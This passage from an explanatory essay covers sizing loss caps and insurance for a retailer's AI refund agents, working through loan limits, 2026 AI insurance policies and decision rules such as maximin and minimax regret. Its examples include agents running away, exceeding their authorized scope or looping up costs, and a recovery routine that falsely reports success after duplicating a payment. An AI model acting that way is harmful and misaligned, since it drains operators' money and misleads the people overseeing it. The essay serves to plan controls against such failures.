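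Retries can also multiply a payment, though less visibly. Jarmak reports a test that killed an agent's process after the agent had requested a change to an outside system but before it had recorded the result. A simple recovery routine sent the request again and reported success. If the request were a refund, the customer could be paid twice for one model decision unless the payment service recognized the duplicate. The rate on the sheet should therefore count payments leaving the account rather than decisions.

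Finally, the model's bill may be the smallest part of a coding agent's cost. Bhati (2026) points out in *Beyond Code Generation* that this bill is easy to see, while the cost of testing, review, rework and incidents is spread across the company. At Google, the author of an average code change spends about 60 minutes getting it through review. If an agent produces a change for $2 and an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, an hour of that time would cost 50 times as much as the model.

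The retailer should add such costs to the largest single effect before multiplying. If each wrongful refund took $25 of staff time to investigate, the 2,400 refunds that 20 copies could issue in 2 hours would add $60,000 in staff costs to the $1.2 million.

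## Deciding how much loss can be absorbed and what insurance will pay

The retailer's refund agents could pay out $1.2 million before someone stopped them, but that figure doesn't measure how much the company could lose and still survive. The company should base its yearly risk budget on its finances rather than on a forecast of agent losses.

### What the operator can bear

An operator's loss-bearing capacity is the most it could lose in a year and still meet its obligations. Several limits apply, and the capacity is the smallest of them:

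- The company needs enough cash for wages, rent and suppliers in its leanest month. Buildings and stock count for little, because it may not be able to sell them by payday.
- A lender may require a borrower to keep a minimum of cash, and may demand early repayment if it doesn't. If the minimum is $1 million and the company's balance never falls below $1.2 million in an ordinary year, it can lose $200,000.
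- The law requires some firms, such as brokers, to hold a minimum of capital, and every employer owes the tax it has withheld from wages.
- Customers' deposits and money held for other sellers may sit in the company's bank account, but the company should subtract them before it counts its cash.

These sums do involve forecasts, but of the company's ordinary income and spending, for which it has years of accounts.

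The retailer's tightest limit is its loan terms, which allow it to lose $200,000 a year. At full speed, its 20 agents can pay out $600,000 an hour, so they could reach that limit in 20 minutes, while a person might take up to 2 hours to notice.

The retailer should budget only $100,000 of the $200,000 for refund losses each year and hold back the rest for other losses that year. A supplier could fail after taking a deposit, or a pipe could burst over the stock. The cap might also fail to block some refunds.

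The retailer would also have to pay for investigating wrongful refunds out of the half it held back. If each investigation took $25 of staff time, a $100,000 loss made up of 2,000 refunds of $50 would cost another $50,000 to investigate, or half of what the retailer held back.

Splitting the money in half is a judgment, which the retailer can check against the worst year of other unplanned losses in its accounts. If those losses once reached $130,000 in a year, holding back $100,000 of the $200,000 is too little, and the refund budget should be at most $70,000.

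### How insurers limit a risk they cannot price

The retailer could try to insure against a larger loss than it can bear alone, but insurers have the same trouble estimating what agents will do. When a risk is hard to model, insurers often begin by defining or limiting what they cover, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage*. An insurer needs probabilities to set a fair price, but not to limit its potential payouts. Each method of limiting payouts has a counterpart that an agent operator could use.

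| Insurer's method | What it does | What an agent operator could set |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per claim | Sets the most the insurer will pay for one claim | A cap on the loss from one run or incident |
| Aggregate limit | Sets the most it will pay for all claims in a year | A yearly budget for all the agents together |
| Sublimit | Sets a lower limit for one kind of loss | A smaller cap on one kind of action, such as issuing store credit |
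| Deductible | Leaves the first part of each loss with the customer | A charge to the department that runs the agents for the first part of each loss |
| Exclusion | Removes a kind of loss from the policy | Removal of a permission |
| Ceiling on one cause | Limits the insurer's total commitments to customers who could all claim after the same event | One cap on all agents that share a model, tool or set of instructions |

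The deductible gives the customer a reason to prevent small losses. A department that pays the first $5,000 of wrongful refunds from its own funds has a similar reason to look into minor errors.

The ceiling on losses from one cause limits the damage from correlated failure, in which many agents or customers fail together. Suppose an insurer sells policies with a yearly limit of $1 million each to companies that all depend on one model provider. If the insurer will risk no more than $50 million on that provider, it has to stop at 50 policies, however unlikely a failure seems.

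How a policy counts claims can matter as much as its limits. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, note that losses from an AI tool's repeated error might count as one claim, with one limit and one deductible, or as many claims. Suppose the retailer's policy has a $1,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per claim, and the agents issue 2,400 wrongful refunds of $500. The insurer pays $1 million if the refunds count as one claim, but nothing if they count as 2,400 claims, because each refund is below the deductible.

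Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. They suggest that AI insurance policies specify what makes several losses count as one event, such as a shared faulty dataset. An operator that caps the loss per incident needs a similar definition. Otherwise, a runaway agent that stops and restarts every few minutes could get a new loss allowance each time.

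### What insurers offered in 2026

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, and insurers paid for losses involving it when the general wording fit. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", as Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's summary of three forms:

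- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from general liability policies.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that deals with a company's products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI broadly enough to include any agent built on a language model, but they make little difference to whether the retailer's refunds are insured. Money that an agent gives away is neither an injury nor damage to someone's property, so a general liability policy would probably not have paid for it even without them. The retailer would need crime, cyber or specialist AI cover.

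State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, according to reporting by The Information summarized in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, which, read literally, would include a spam filter. *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, the law firm Jones Day's advice to policyholders, argues that established legal principles require reading such exclusions narrowly.

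Most insurers, however, have not stated a position on AI losses. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that two RAND researchers studied insurers' filings with regulators. They counted an insurer as silent if they found no stated position, so the silent group would include any insurer whose position they missed.

Cyber insurers have begun to use sublimits, which cap payouts for AI-related losses below a policy's total limit. Life Insurance International, summarizing a Financial Times report, describes a $5 million QBE policy that would pay only about $250,000 for "LLMjacking", in which criminals use a company's AI models at its expense. That is 5%, although the same article puts the AI sublimits of QBE and another insurer, Beazley, at roughly 10%. Beazley said its wording was still a draft and not in any active policy. In Insurance Business'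 *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, broker Daniel Winn says he has seen some insurers cover AI up to a policy's full limit and one or two cap it at around £250,000.

Specialist insurers offer much more cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists an AI liability policy from Armilla with a limit that rose to $25 million in January 2026, and a $50 million policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer. PYMNTS reports that such policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Trout and colleagues consider current limits ten to a hundred times too small for the largest deployments. But the retailer's exposure is only $1.2 million, which is below even the $2 million limit, so for a small operator a policy's terms matter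 more than its headline limit.

The policy that best fits a runaway agent goes on sale on January 1, 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes cover for "AI Incidents", such as an agent exceeding its authorized scope. One part may pay for unauthorized usage charges from loops, escalating tasks or failures to enforce spending limits, which is close to how the accounting agent ran up its $50,000 bill. Another part may pay for unrecovered funds lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures, and this seems to include the retailer's wrongful refunds. The announcement gives no limits, deductibles or prices, and a buyer would need all three to judge what the cover is worth.

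### A map of public wording

Leung and colleagues also tried to map the market as of May 2026. They listed 55 threats, taken largely from security catalogs, and 26 insurance products and exclusion regimes. Fourteen of the 26 were products or additions that offered AI cover, six were older kinds of policy such as cyber and crime, and six were sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people separately judged from public material whether the insurer covered the threat, excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no position. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious answer when discussion didn't settle them.

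In 969 pairs, or about two-thirds, there was no position to record. The other 461 divided as follows:

| Position | Pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

Coverage varied widely by threat. Nine products covered copyright and similar infringement, and eight covered hallucination, in which a model invents facts. Coverage for attacks that run up a company's usage bill was mostly unclear, and few of the AI products dealt with them specifically, so Cowbell's policy would fill a gap.

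The paper also applies six tests of insurability to particular threats: losses should be random, measurable, independent of one another, limited in size, affordable to insure and not deliberate. Hallucination passes all six. The failure of a widely used model provider does not meet the tests for independence, size and affordability, and no product in the study covers the combined losses it would cause across many companies.

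CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a harsher 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group. The association found that generative AI as a whole fails three of nine insurability criteria and strains five more. An operator will probably find it more useful to judge each threat separately, since it can insure some losses and cap others.

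Leung and colleagues treat the 52.7% figure as an upper bound, because a product page that named a threat was enough for a "covered" code, while the contract behind it might be much narrower. They also count common and rare threats equally, and several of the 55 threats overlap, so the figure doesn't mean that a company has a better than even chance of being paid. Most of the 26 entries were included because an insurer had said something public about AI, so the figure doesn't describe insurers in general. It is therefore consistent with RAND's finding that most insurers are silent.

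Almost no claims data exist for checking the map. Armilla and AIUC had sold this cover for less than two policy years. A companion study compared the threats with 3,054 public AI incidents. It found seven instances of cover for model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but no recorded incidents of it. It found three instances of cover for deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Some of this mismatch may come from gaps in the incident records, since a gradual decline in a model's accuracy is rarely reported in the news.

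### Many claims from one cause

An insurer can more easily afford the loss from one retailer's runaway agent than claims from thousands of customers in the same week. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the build-up of commitments that could all fall due together. Trout and colleagues find several sources besides the concentration of model providers. Three companies supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A fault in a popular application can reach all its customers, and one court ruling can widen the liability of a whole industry. An attack might spread from agent to agent through the text they exchange. Agents at different companies could also react to one another's errors, much as automated trading programs have caused sudden market crashes.

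So far, researchers have mostly demonstrated such failures in tests, and none has caused a major insured loss. Many software developers keep a second model provider ready, and rapid updates can remove a weakness before attackers use it widely. Trout and colleagues judge the present danger to be low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect this to change quickly as companies depend more on agents.

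For now, insurers rely on low limits and on exclusions for losses that begin with a model provider. Such an exclusion could remove cover for one of the retailer's worst cases, a model update that makes all 20 copies misread the refund policy. It could also lead to a long dispute, because without detailed logs nobody may be able to tell whether the provider's model or the retailer's own instructions caused the refunds. A hard cap shared by the 20 copies would stop the payments whichever was the cause.

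### Whether insurance can replace a cap

If the retailer could buy a $2 million policy covering wrongful refunds, it might seem wasteful to hold the agents to $100,000 a year and interrupt their work when they reach that limit. Refund losses are simple to value, and people ordinarily buy insurance to avoid a large uncertain loss by paying a known premium.

The policy may pay much less than its headline figure. If it had a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 sublimit for payments made by AI, the insurer would pay $250,000 of a $1.2 million loss. The retailer would bear the remaining $950,000, nearly five times what it can lose in a year.

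Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already cover some of it and explicit cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They put the cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion in the US alone, though Trout and colleagues give about $16 billion for the whole world. Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about growth, customers could still bear most of their losses. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers only 28% of losses in the average breach at an insured company.

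Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that a company may hold several policies and find that none covers the whole event, because insurers are narrowing cyber, professional and management policies separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* recommends asking whether a policy still applies if the company's own AI causes the loss and there is no attacker, as with the accounting agent's loop.

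Insurance can also pay too late. If the agents lost $300,000 in March and the insurer paid in September, the retailer could breach its loan terms in between, so it should leave possible insurance payments out of its loss capacity. Fenwick suggests that companies consider a captive, an insurer owned by the business it insures, for AI losses that other insurers won't cover. A captive can help a large group set money aside, but that money is still the group's own, and a captive would do little for a company that can lose only $200,000.

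Insurance may also make the insured less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. A retailer that expects its insurer to pay for wrongful refunds has less reason to accept the cost and delay of a cap, so it may give the agents wider permissions, and losses may rise. Insurance against crime can also encourage criminals, which matters here because part of the retailer's exposure is to fraud.

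Insurers reply that they can require customers to keep certain safeguards running as a condition of cover, charge less for better safeguards, and refuse claims from customers who misstated what they had in place. Trout and colleagues point to discounts of up to 25% for well-protected buyers of cyber insurance, and to premium differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by around 70% over four years for insured companies, compared with 250% across the economy.

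The survey is encouraging, but companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, or insurers may have turned careless ones away. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt whether cyber insurers improve security, but argue that better insurers do more than price accurately. The share of premiums spent on claims differed by 53 percentage points between the best and worst quartiles of large US cyber insurers in 2019, and by 74 points in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. The wider gap could reflect stricter controls, but it could equally reflect insurers choosing safer customers.

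Conditions of cover are a reason to have a cap, even if they work well. An insurer that requires a spending limit is relying on the customer to stop the loss, and it may refuse to pay if someone had switched the limit off. Cowbell's policy lists failures to enforce spending limits among the losses it may cover. A buyer should ask whether that includes a limit an employee disabled to clear a backlog, or only one that failed because of a software fault.

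The retailer should keep its refund budget at $100,000 whether or not it buys insurance. Insurance is most useful for losses that a refund cap cannot limit, such as customers' claims after a leak of their records, and for excess refunds if the cap fails. The retailer should choose a deductible that fits within its $100,000 reserve. With a deductible of $50,000, two claims in a year would use up that reserve.

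## Choosing a rule for the size of the cap

The retailer has set aside $100,000 a year for refund losses. It now needs a cap, which software can check, on how much one copy of the agent may pay out in a day. Software cannot reliably tell a wrongful refund from a proper one, so the cap has to count both. A low cap limits the damage from a runaway agent, but it also blocks honest customers' refunds on busy days.

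Since the 1940s, statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for making such a choice without probabilities, and the rules often give different answers. Suppose the retailer is considering daily caps of $1,000, $5,000 and $20,000 per copy, or having no agent and leaving all refunds to its staff. Customers bring each copy $1,000 of proper refunds on a normal day, $5,000 on a busy day and $20,000 in a surge. Each dollar of proper refunds that a copy handles is worth 30 cents to the retailer. A runaway pays out the whole cap and does nothing useful. The net gain per copy per day is then:

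| Daily cap per copy | Normal day | Busy day | Surge | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $300 | $300 | $300 | −$1,000 |
| $5,000 | $300 | $1,500 | $1,500 | −$5,000 |
| $20,000 | $300 | $1,500 | $6,000 | −$20,000 |

The table's figures apply when the cap works and the retailer recovers none of the money a runaway agent pays out. They also leave out any benefit from refunds above the cap. In practice, staff would handle many of those refunds, so a low cap would cost less than the table shows.

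### Judging each option by its worst case

The oldest of the modern rules, now known as maximin, comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who set out a general theory of decisions in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949). Under maximin, the retailer compares options only by their worst outcomes and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are $0 with no agent and losses of $1,000, $5,000 and $20,000 with the three caps, so the retailer would choose to have no agent.

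Maximin would lead to the same choice for any agent that could lose a single dollar, however much the agent earned on other days. Evidence that a loss is unlikely wouldn't change that choice. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of a ladder that might be defective. Replacing it loses 1 unit of value, a fall loses 10, and using the old ladder safely gains 1. Under maximin, the owner should throw the ladder away even after tests indicate that it is sound. Likewise, ten years without a runaway would not change the choice for the retailer, as long as a runaway remained possible.

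Maximin's choice can also change for irrelevant reasons. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) list a principle called bonus invariance, which says that adding the same amount to every option in one column should not affect the choice. Suppose the retailer had to pay a $2,000 fee on every normal day, with or without an agent. The worst outcome with no agent would become a loss of $2,000. With a $1,000 cap, it would be a loss of $1,700, because the copy would earn back $300. Maximin would now favor the $1,000 cap.

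Maximin suits some of the retailer's decisions. If an agent can export the whole customer database but doesn't need to, the worst case is terrible and the retailer loses almost nothing by removing that ability.

### Judging each option by its largest regret

Savage proposed comparing each option's result with the best result the retailer could have achieved on the same kind of day. The shortfall is the option's regret. In a surge, for example, the best option is the $20,000 cap, which earns $6,000. The $1,000 cap earns $300, so its regret is $5,700. The rule, called minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

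| Daily cap per copy | Normal day | Busy day | Surge | Runaway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $300 | $1,500 | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| $1,000 | $0 | $1,200 | $5,700 | $1,000 | $5,700 |
| $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $4,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

With the $20,000 cap included, the rule selects the $5,000 cap. But the retailer can't afford the $20,000 cap. If all 20 copies failed on the same day, it would lose $400,000, twice what its loan terms allow in a year. Removing that option lowers the best possible result in a surge from $6,000 to $1,500. The largest regrets become $1,500 with no agent, $1,200 with the $1,000 cap and $5,000 with the $5,000 cap. The rule now selects the $1,000 cap, although nothing about the $1,000 or $5,000 caps has changed.

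Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrates it with a customer who asks the butcher for duck instead of chicken after learning that the shop also has geese. Savage replies that nobody claims the rule finds the best option, and calls it a rule of thumb for cases where "best" has no workable meaning.

That defense is fair in statistics but less reassuring in a company, where someone chooses which options to list. If the retailer could choose any cap up to $20,000, minimax regret would give $4,615, where the regret in a surge equals the regret in a runaway. If the list stopped at $5,000, it would give $1,154. A manager who wanted a looser cap could get one by adding an option that nobody intended to adopt. Savage also allows choosing between options at random, but this would only reduce the largest average regret on the full list to the same $4,615, and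 a lender might object to a randomly chosen loss limit.

Savage thought the rule persuasive mainly when it guarantees a small regret and the alternatives risk a much larger one. The retailer's full list doesn't meet this condition, because choosing $5,000 over $1,000 reduces the largest regret by only $700 but raises the regret in a runaway by $4,000. Savage discusses a similar case, which he attributes to Herman Rubin, about estimating how often a coin lands heads. After 100,000 tosses, the minimax estimate beats the usual one by 0.64% if the coin is perfectly fair and does worse if the true rate is more than four percentage points from one half, so most people would use the usual estimate.

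Minimax regret may not fully avoid the ladder problem either. In *Minimax and the value of information*, Sadler (2015) recounts a 1992 argument by Giovanni Parmigiani that minimax regret can lead someone to ignore extensive evidence.

### Mixing the best and worst cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in 1951. The decision-maker chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for each option's best outcome, gives the remaining weight to its worst outcome, and picks the option with the highest weighted average. The rule reduces to maximin when *w* is 0 and to picking the option with the best possible outcome when *w* is 1.

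For caps, the compromise never produces a middle answer. A cap of *C* dollars has a best outcome of 0.3*C* and a worst outcome of −*C*, so its score is

0.3*Cw* − *C*(1 − *w*) = *C*(1.3*w* − 1).

If *w* is below 10/13, or about 77%, every cap has a negative score and the retailer should use no agent. Above 10/13, every score is positive and grows with the cap, so the retailer should choose the largest cap. At *w* = 0.8, for instance, the scores are $40, $200 and $800. A slight change in a manager's optimism could take the retailer from using no agent to risking $20,000 per copy.

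The rule also ignores everything between the extremes. An agent that lost $5,000 on normal and busy days as well as in a runaway, and earned $1,500 only in a surge, would score exactly the same as the $5,000 cap in the table. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains why Hurwicz accepted this. He showed that four mild-looking conditions rule out any role for the middle cases:

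- Preferences are consistent, so someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- An option that does at least as well in every case is at least as good overall.
- Swapping the labels on the cases makes no difference.
- Splitting one case into two, with the same results in both, makes no difference.

To illustrate the proof, suppose that in three cases option A pays −$5,000, −$5,000 and $1,500, and option B pays $1,500, $1,500 and −$5,000. Each option pays the same amount in the first two cases, so the fourth condition allows merging them. A then pays −$5,000 in the merged case and $1,500 in the other, while B pays the reverse. The options now differ only in how the cases are labelled, so they are equally good. But B's original results can be reordered as −$5,000, $1,500 and $1,500, which match A's except that the middle one is $6,500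 higher. Since that improvement doesn't make B better than A, no smaller change in a middle case can make a difference either.

The same article points out that these conditions nearly contradict one another. They do contradict one another if we add the natural requirement that an option must rank strictly higher when it is better in some case and worse in none. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, Arrow and Hurwicz's published version of the result, presents the conditions as a description of complete ignorance. The retailer isn't completely ignorant, because its sales records show that normal days are far more common than surges. It therefore has good reason to reject the third condition, which gives that knowledge no weight.

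Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules of this kind by the conditions they satisfy. According to TU Delft's slides, Wald's and Hurwicz's rules violate bonus invariance, the condition that adding the same amount to every payoff in a column should not change how the options rank. Savage's rule satisfies this condition because the addition leaves every regret unchanged, but introducing a new option can change how his rule ranks the existing ones.

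### Fixing the acceptable loss first

A simpler approach is to decide what loss is tolerable, discard every option that could exceed it, and choose the most profitable of the rest. Suppose the retailer decides that no copy may lose more than $2,000 in a day. If all 20 copies failed together on two days in a year, they would lose at most $80,000, within the $100,000 budget. Only the $1,000 cap and having no agent meet the limit. The retailer chooses the $1,000 cap because it earns $300 on every day without a runaway. Adding or removing a $20,000 cap as an option doesn't change this choice, because that cap exceeds the limit.

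Traders also start from a limit on losses. *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (Geman, Geman and Taleb, 2014) describes professional investors as controlling their possible losses with stop-losses, which close a position once it has lost a set amount, and knowing little else about how their returns will behave. Standard portfolio theory instead starts from a full probability distribution or a formula for the investor's preferences. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which includes a later version of the paper, adds that clients and regulators impose many of these limits. The retailer's lender also imposes a limit, through the terms of the loan.

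The paper fixes the loss limits and then assumes as little as possible about everything else. It does this by maximizing entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. An investor specifies a threshold loss, the chance of exceeding it, the average loss beyond it, and the average return overall. The most unpredictable distribution that fits these figures consists of two exponential curves, one on each side of the threshold. With a perfect stop-loss, the curve beyond the threshold disappears.

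The retailer can follow the steps in the same order without using the curves. For a copy that stops at a $1,000 loss and averages a $200 gain, the formula would give a 57% chance of losing money on a given day. That figure would be reasonable if nothing were known about ordinary days, but the retailer knows a lot about them, including that a copy with this cap can never earn more than $300.

Geman and colleagues also recommend what traders call a barbell, which combines very safe holdings with very risky ones. An investor with 80% in cash can't lose more than 20%, whichever model of the market is right. The retailer can copy the safe half by keeping most of its money where the agents can't spend it. The risky half makes less sense for refunds. Risky investments can bring enormous gains, but a refund agent earns at most 30 cents on the dollar.

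A stop-loss can fail because a falling market can jump past the price at which the trader meant to sell. A hard cap doesn't have this problem. But the rule's result depends heavily on the limit. A limit of $5,000 would have led to the $5,000 cap, and the rule doesn't show how much profit the retailer gives up by setting a tight limit. To estimate that, the retailer needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities.

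### Working with a range of probabilities

The retailer can estimate demand even if it can't estimate runaways. Suppose that, of the days without a runaway, 90% are normal, 8% are busy and 2% are surges. A copy would then average $300 on such days with the $1,000 cap, $420 with the $5,000 cap and $510 with the $20,000 cap. If *p* is the chance that a copy runs away on a given day, the average gains over all days are

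- $300 − $1,300*p* with the $1,000 cap,
- $420 − $5,420*p* with the $5,000 cap,
- $510 − $20,510*p* with the $20,000 cap.

Comparing these shows which choice is best on average for each value of *p*:

| Daily chance of a runaway | Best choice on average |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6% | $20,000 cap |
| 0.6% to 2.9% | $5,000 cap |
| 2.9% to 23% | $1,000 cap |
| Above 23% | No agent |

If the retailer can say only that *p* lies somewhere in a range, it could use the rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986). A prior is a probability held before seeing the evidence. The rule is to calculate each option's average under every prior that seems possible and choose the option whose lowest average is highest.

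The paper starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. People can win $100 by guessing the color of a ball drawn from either urn. Many don't mind which color they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability explains this preference, because if black has less than an even chance in the second urn, red must have more. A range of probabilities does explain it. If the chance of black in the second urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a bet on either color there could pay as little as $40 on average, while a bet on the first urn pays $50 on average.

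Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who satisfies certain conditions chooses as though following this rule with some set of priors. The two most important conditions are that mixing each of two options with the same sure thing must not reverse the preference between them, and that a mixture of two equally attractive options must be at least as attractive as either one. The second condition reflects the value of hedging. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which color to bet on in the second urn has an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

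For the retailer, each cap's average is lowest when *p* is at the top of its range. If *p* could be as high as 5%, the lowest averages are $235 with the $1,000 cap, $149 with the $5,000 cap and a loss of about $516 with the $20,000 cap, so the rule picks the $1,000 cap. If *p* could be no higher than 1%, it picks the $5,000 cap, with a lowest average of about $366. If *p* could be anything up to 100%, the choice is the same as under Wald's maximin rule, which is to use no agent. Evidence about *p* can therefore change the choice, which it could not under maximin. By the rule of three, 60 independent clean days for a copy would bring the upper limit down to about 5%, and 300 would bring it down to about 1%. An attacker or an unannounced model update could make either limit invalid.

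In Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, the decision-maker starts with a single estimate and a minimum acceptable result. For each option, they find the largest error in the estimate at which the option still achieves that result, then choose the option with the largest such error. Suppose the retailer guesses that *p* is 0.5% and wants an average of at least $100 a day from each copy. The retailer would choose the $1,000 cap, which meets that target until *p* reaches 15.4%, compared with 5.9% for the $5,000 cap and 2.0% for the $20,000 cap. But the $1,000 cap can never average $350 a day. If that were the target, the retailer would choose the $5,000 cap, which meets it until *p* reaches 1.3%, compared with 0.8% for the $20,000 cap.

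Moshe Sniedovich objects that an info-gap analysis covers only values near the estimate. When uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be far from the truth, so an option that does well near the estimate may do badly at the true value. He also argues that info-gap theory is a form of maximin. Ben-Haim replies that the theory is meant to find a good enough result rather than the best worst case, and that the worst case may be unlimited if the possible errors are.

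Sniedovich's first objection is serious, but it matters little in the retailer's example. Only *p* is uncertain, and only a higher *p* is bad, so the tolerable limits of 15.4%, 5.9% and 2.0% would be the same if the first guess had been 0.1%. The objection matters more when several quantities are uncertain. If demand were uncertain too, the retailer would have to decide how large an error in demand counts as equal to a one-point error in *p*, and that decision could determine which option wins.

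Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and others at the research organization RAND developed, is a procedure for finding and improving options. It has no fixed formula for choosing among them. Applied to caps, it would go roughly as follows:

1. Propose a cap.
2. Simulate it under thousands of combinations of assumptions about demand, runaways and how many copies fail together, without deciding how likely each combination is.
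3. Use statistical software to find the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Change the cap, or add another safeguard, to deal with those conditions.
5. Repeat, and show the decision-makers what each version gains and gives up.

The retailer hardly needs a simulation to find the main result. With a $5,000 cap, 20 runaways use up the yearly budget, and they could all happen on one day, whereas a $1,000 cap raises that number to 100. The full procedure is worth the effort for a company with many kinds of agents whose failures affect one another, because nobody could work out the consequences on paper.

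### Whether every cap implies a probability

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, would say that the retailer cannot avoid choosing a probability. If the average gain is all that matters and demand is as described, the $1,000 cap is the best choice only when *p* is between 2.9% and 23%. A retailer that picks that cap is acting as though each copy runs away at least once every 34 days or so. If its managers believe that *p* is 0.5%, they are giving up about $99 per copy per day compared with the $5,000 cap.

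Savage proposed minimax regret but took the Bayesian side of this argument. He held that anyone who can rank all their options consistently, and who respects the sure-thing principle, has in effect adopted personal probabilities. Under that principle, someone who would prefer A to B if they knew an event would happen, and also if they knew it wouldn't, should prefer A to B when they don't know. He also showed that ignoring what one knows can be foolish. Offered an even bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970, someone following minimax regret would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although any sensible person would have bet against obsolescence.

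The simplest way to supply the missing probabilities is to treat every column of the table as equally likely, a rule usually credited to Pierre-Simon Laplace. The averages are then $0 with no agent and losses of $25, $425 and $3,050 with the three caps, so under this rule the retailer should not use an agent. But if the retailer splits normal days into weekdays and weekends, the table has five columns, and the $1,000 cap has the highest average, a gain of $40. Under this rule, whether the retailer uses an agent can therefore depend on how it draws the table.

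Savage himself offers one reply to the Bayesians. He imagines a friend urging him to take an option that, by Savage's own probabilities, has a much lower expected loss than the minimax option. He says he might refuse because he is too unsure of his own judgments to rely on those probabilities, but is certain of the most he could lose. The retailer is in a similar position. A manager who says that *p* is 0.5% might say 3% the next morning, which would change the best cap from $20,000 to $1,000.

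Gilboa and Schmeidler's result gives a coherent account of choices that fit no single probability. A strict Bayesian would say that people who choose this way are making a mistake, and no experiment can settle whether they are.

A company's better reply is that the average gain isn't all that matters. Losing $400,000 in a day would put the retailer in breach of its loan terms, and earning the money back later would not undo the breach. A Bayesian can allow for this by giving such a loss extra weight, but would then need to know the chance that many copies fail on the same day, which the retailer knows even less about than *p*.

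The objection does show that a cap has drawbacks, and that before choosing one, a company should ask what it would have to believe for the benefits to outweigh them.

### Break-even probabilities

The retailer can answer that by finding the daily probability of a runaway, *p*, at which the agent breaks even. If a good day gains *G* and a runaway loses *L*, the agent breaks even when *G*(1 − *p*) = *Lp*, or *p* = *G*/(*G* + *L*). A retailer that believes *p* is lower than this should expect the agent to make money.

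By the rule of three, it takes about 3 divided by the break-even probability in clean copy-days to show with 95% confidence that *p* is below it. A copy-day is one copy working for one day. Counting only the $300 that a copy earns on a normal day, the results are:

| Daily cap per copy | Loss in a runaway | Break-even chance per day | Clean copy-days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 23% | 13 |
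| $5,000 | $5,000 | 5.7% | 53 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | 1.5% | 203 |
| None | $60,000 | 0.5% | 603 |

Without a cap, one copy's exposure is $60,000, and justifying the deployment would take 603 clean copy-days. A $1,000 cap reduces that to about 13. This is probably the best argument for a cap when losses are hard to estimate, because the retailer can judge whether *p* is below 23% much more easily than whether it is below 0.5%.

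These figures assume that every good day brings in at least $300 and that a runaway costs no more than the loss shown, including any investigation and lost customers. If each $1,000 runaway also took $500 of staff time, the break-even chance would fall from 23% to 17%, and the evidence needed would rise to 18 copy-days. The figures also assume that the test days resemble later ones and that nobody is trying to cause a runaway.

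The days must be independent as well. Twenty copies would complete 13 copy-days before the end of their first day, but they share a model and instructions, so the retailer might learn little more from that day than from one copy's day. Running a single copy on 13 separate days would give better evidence, though it would still miss a fault that appears only at the end of the month.

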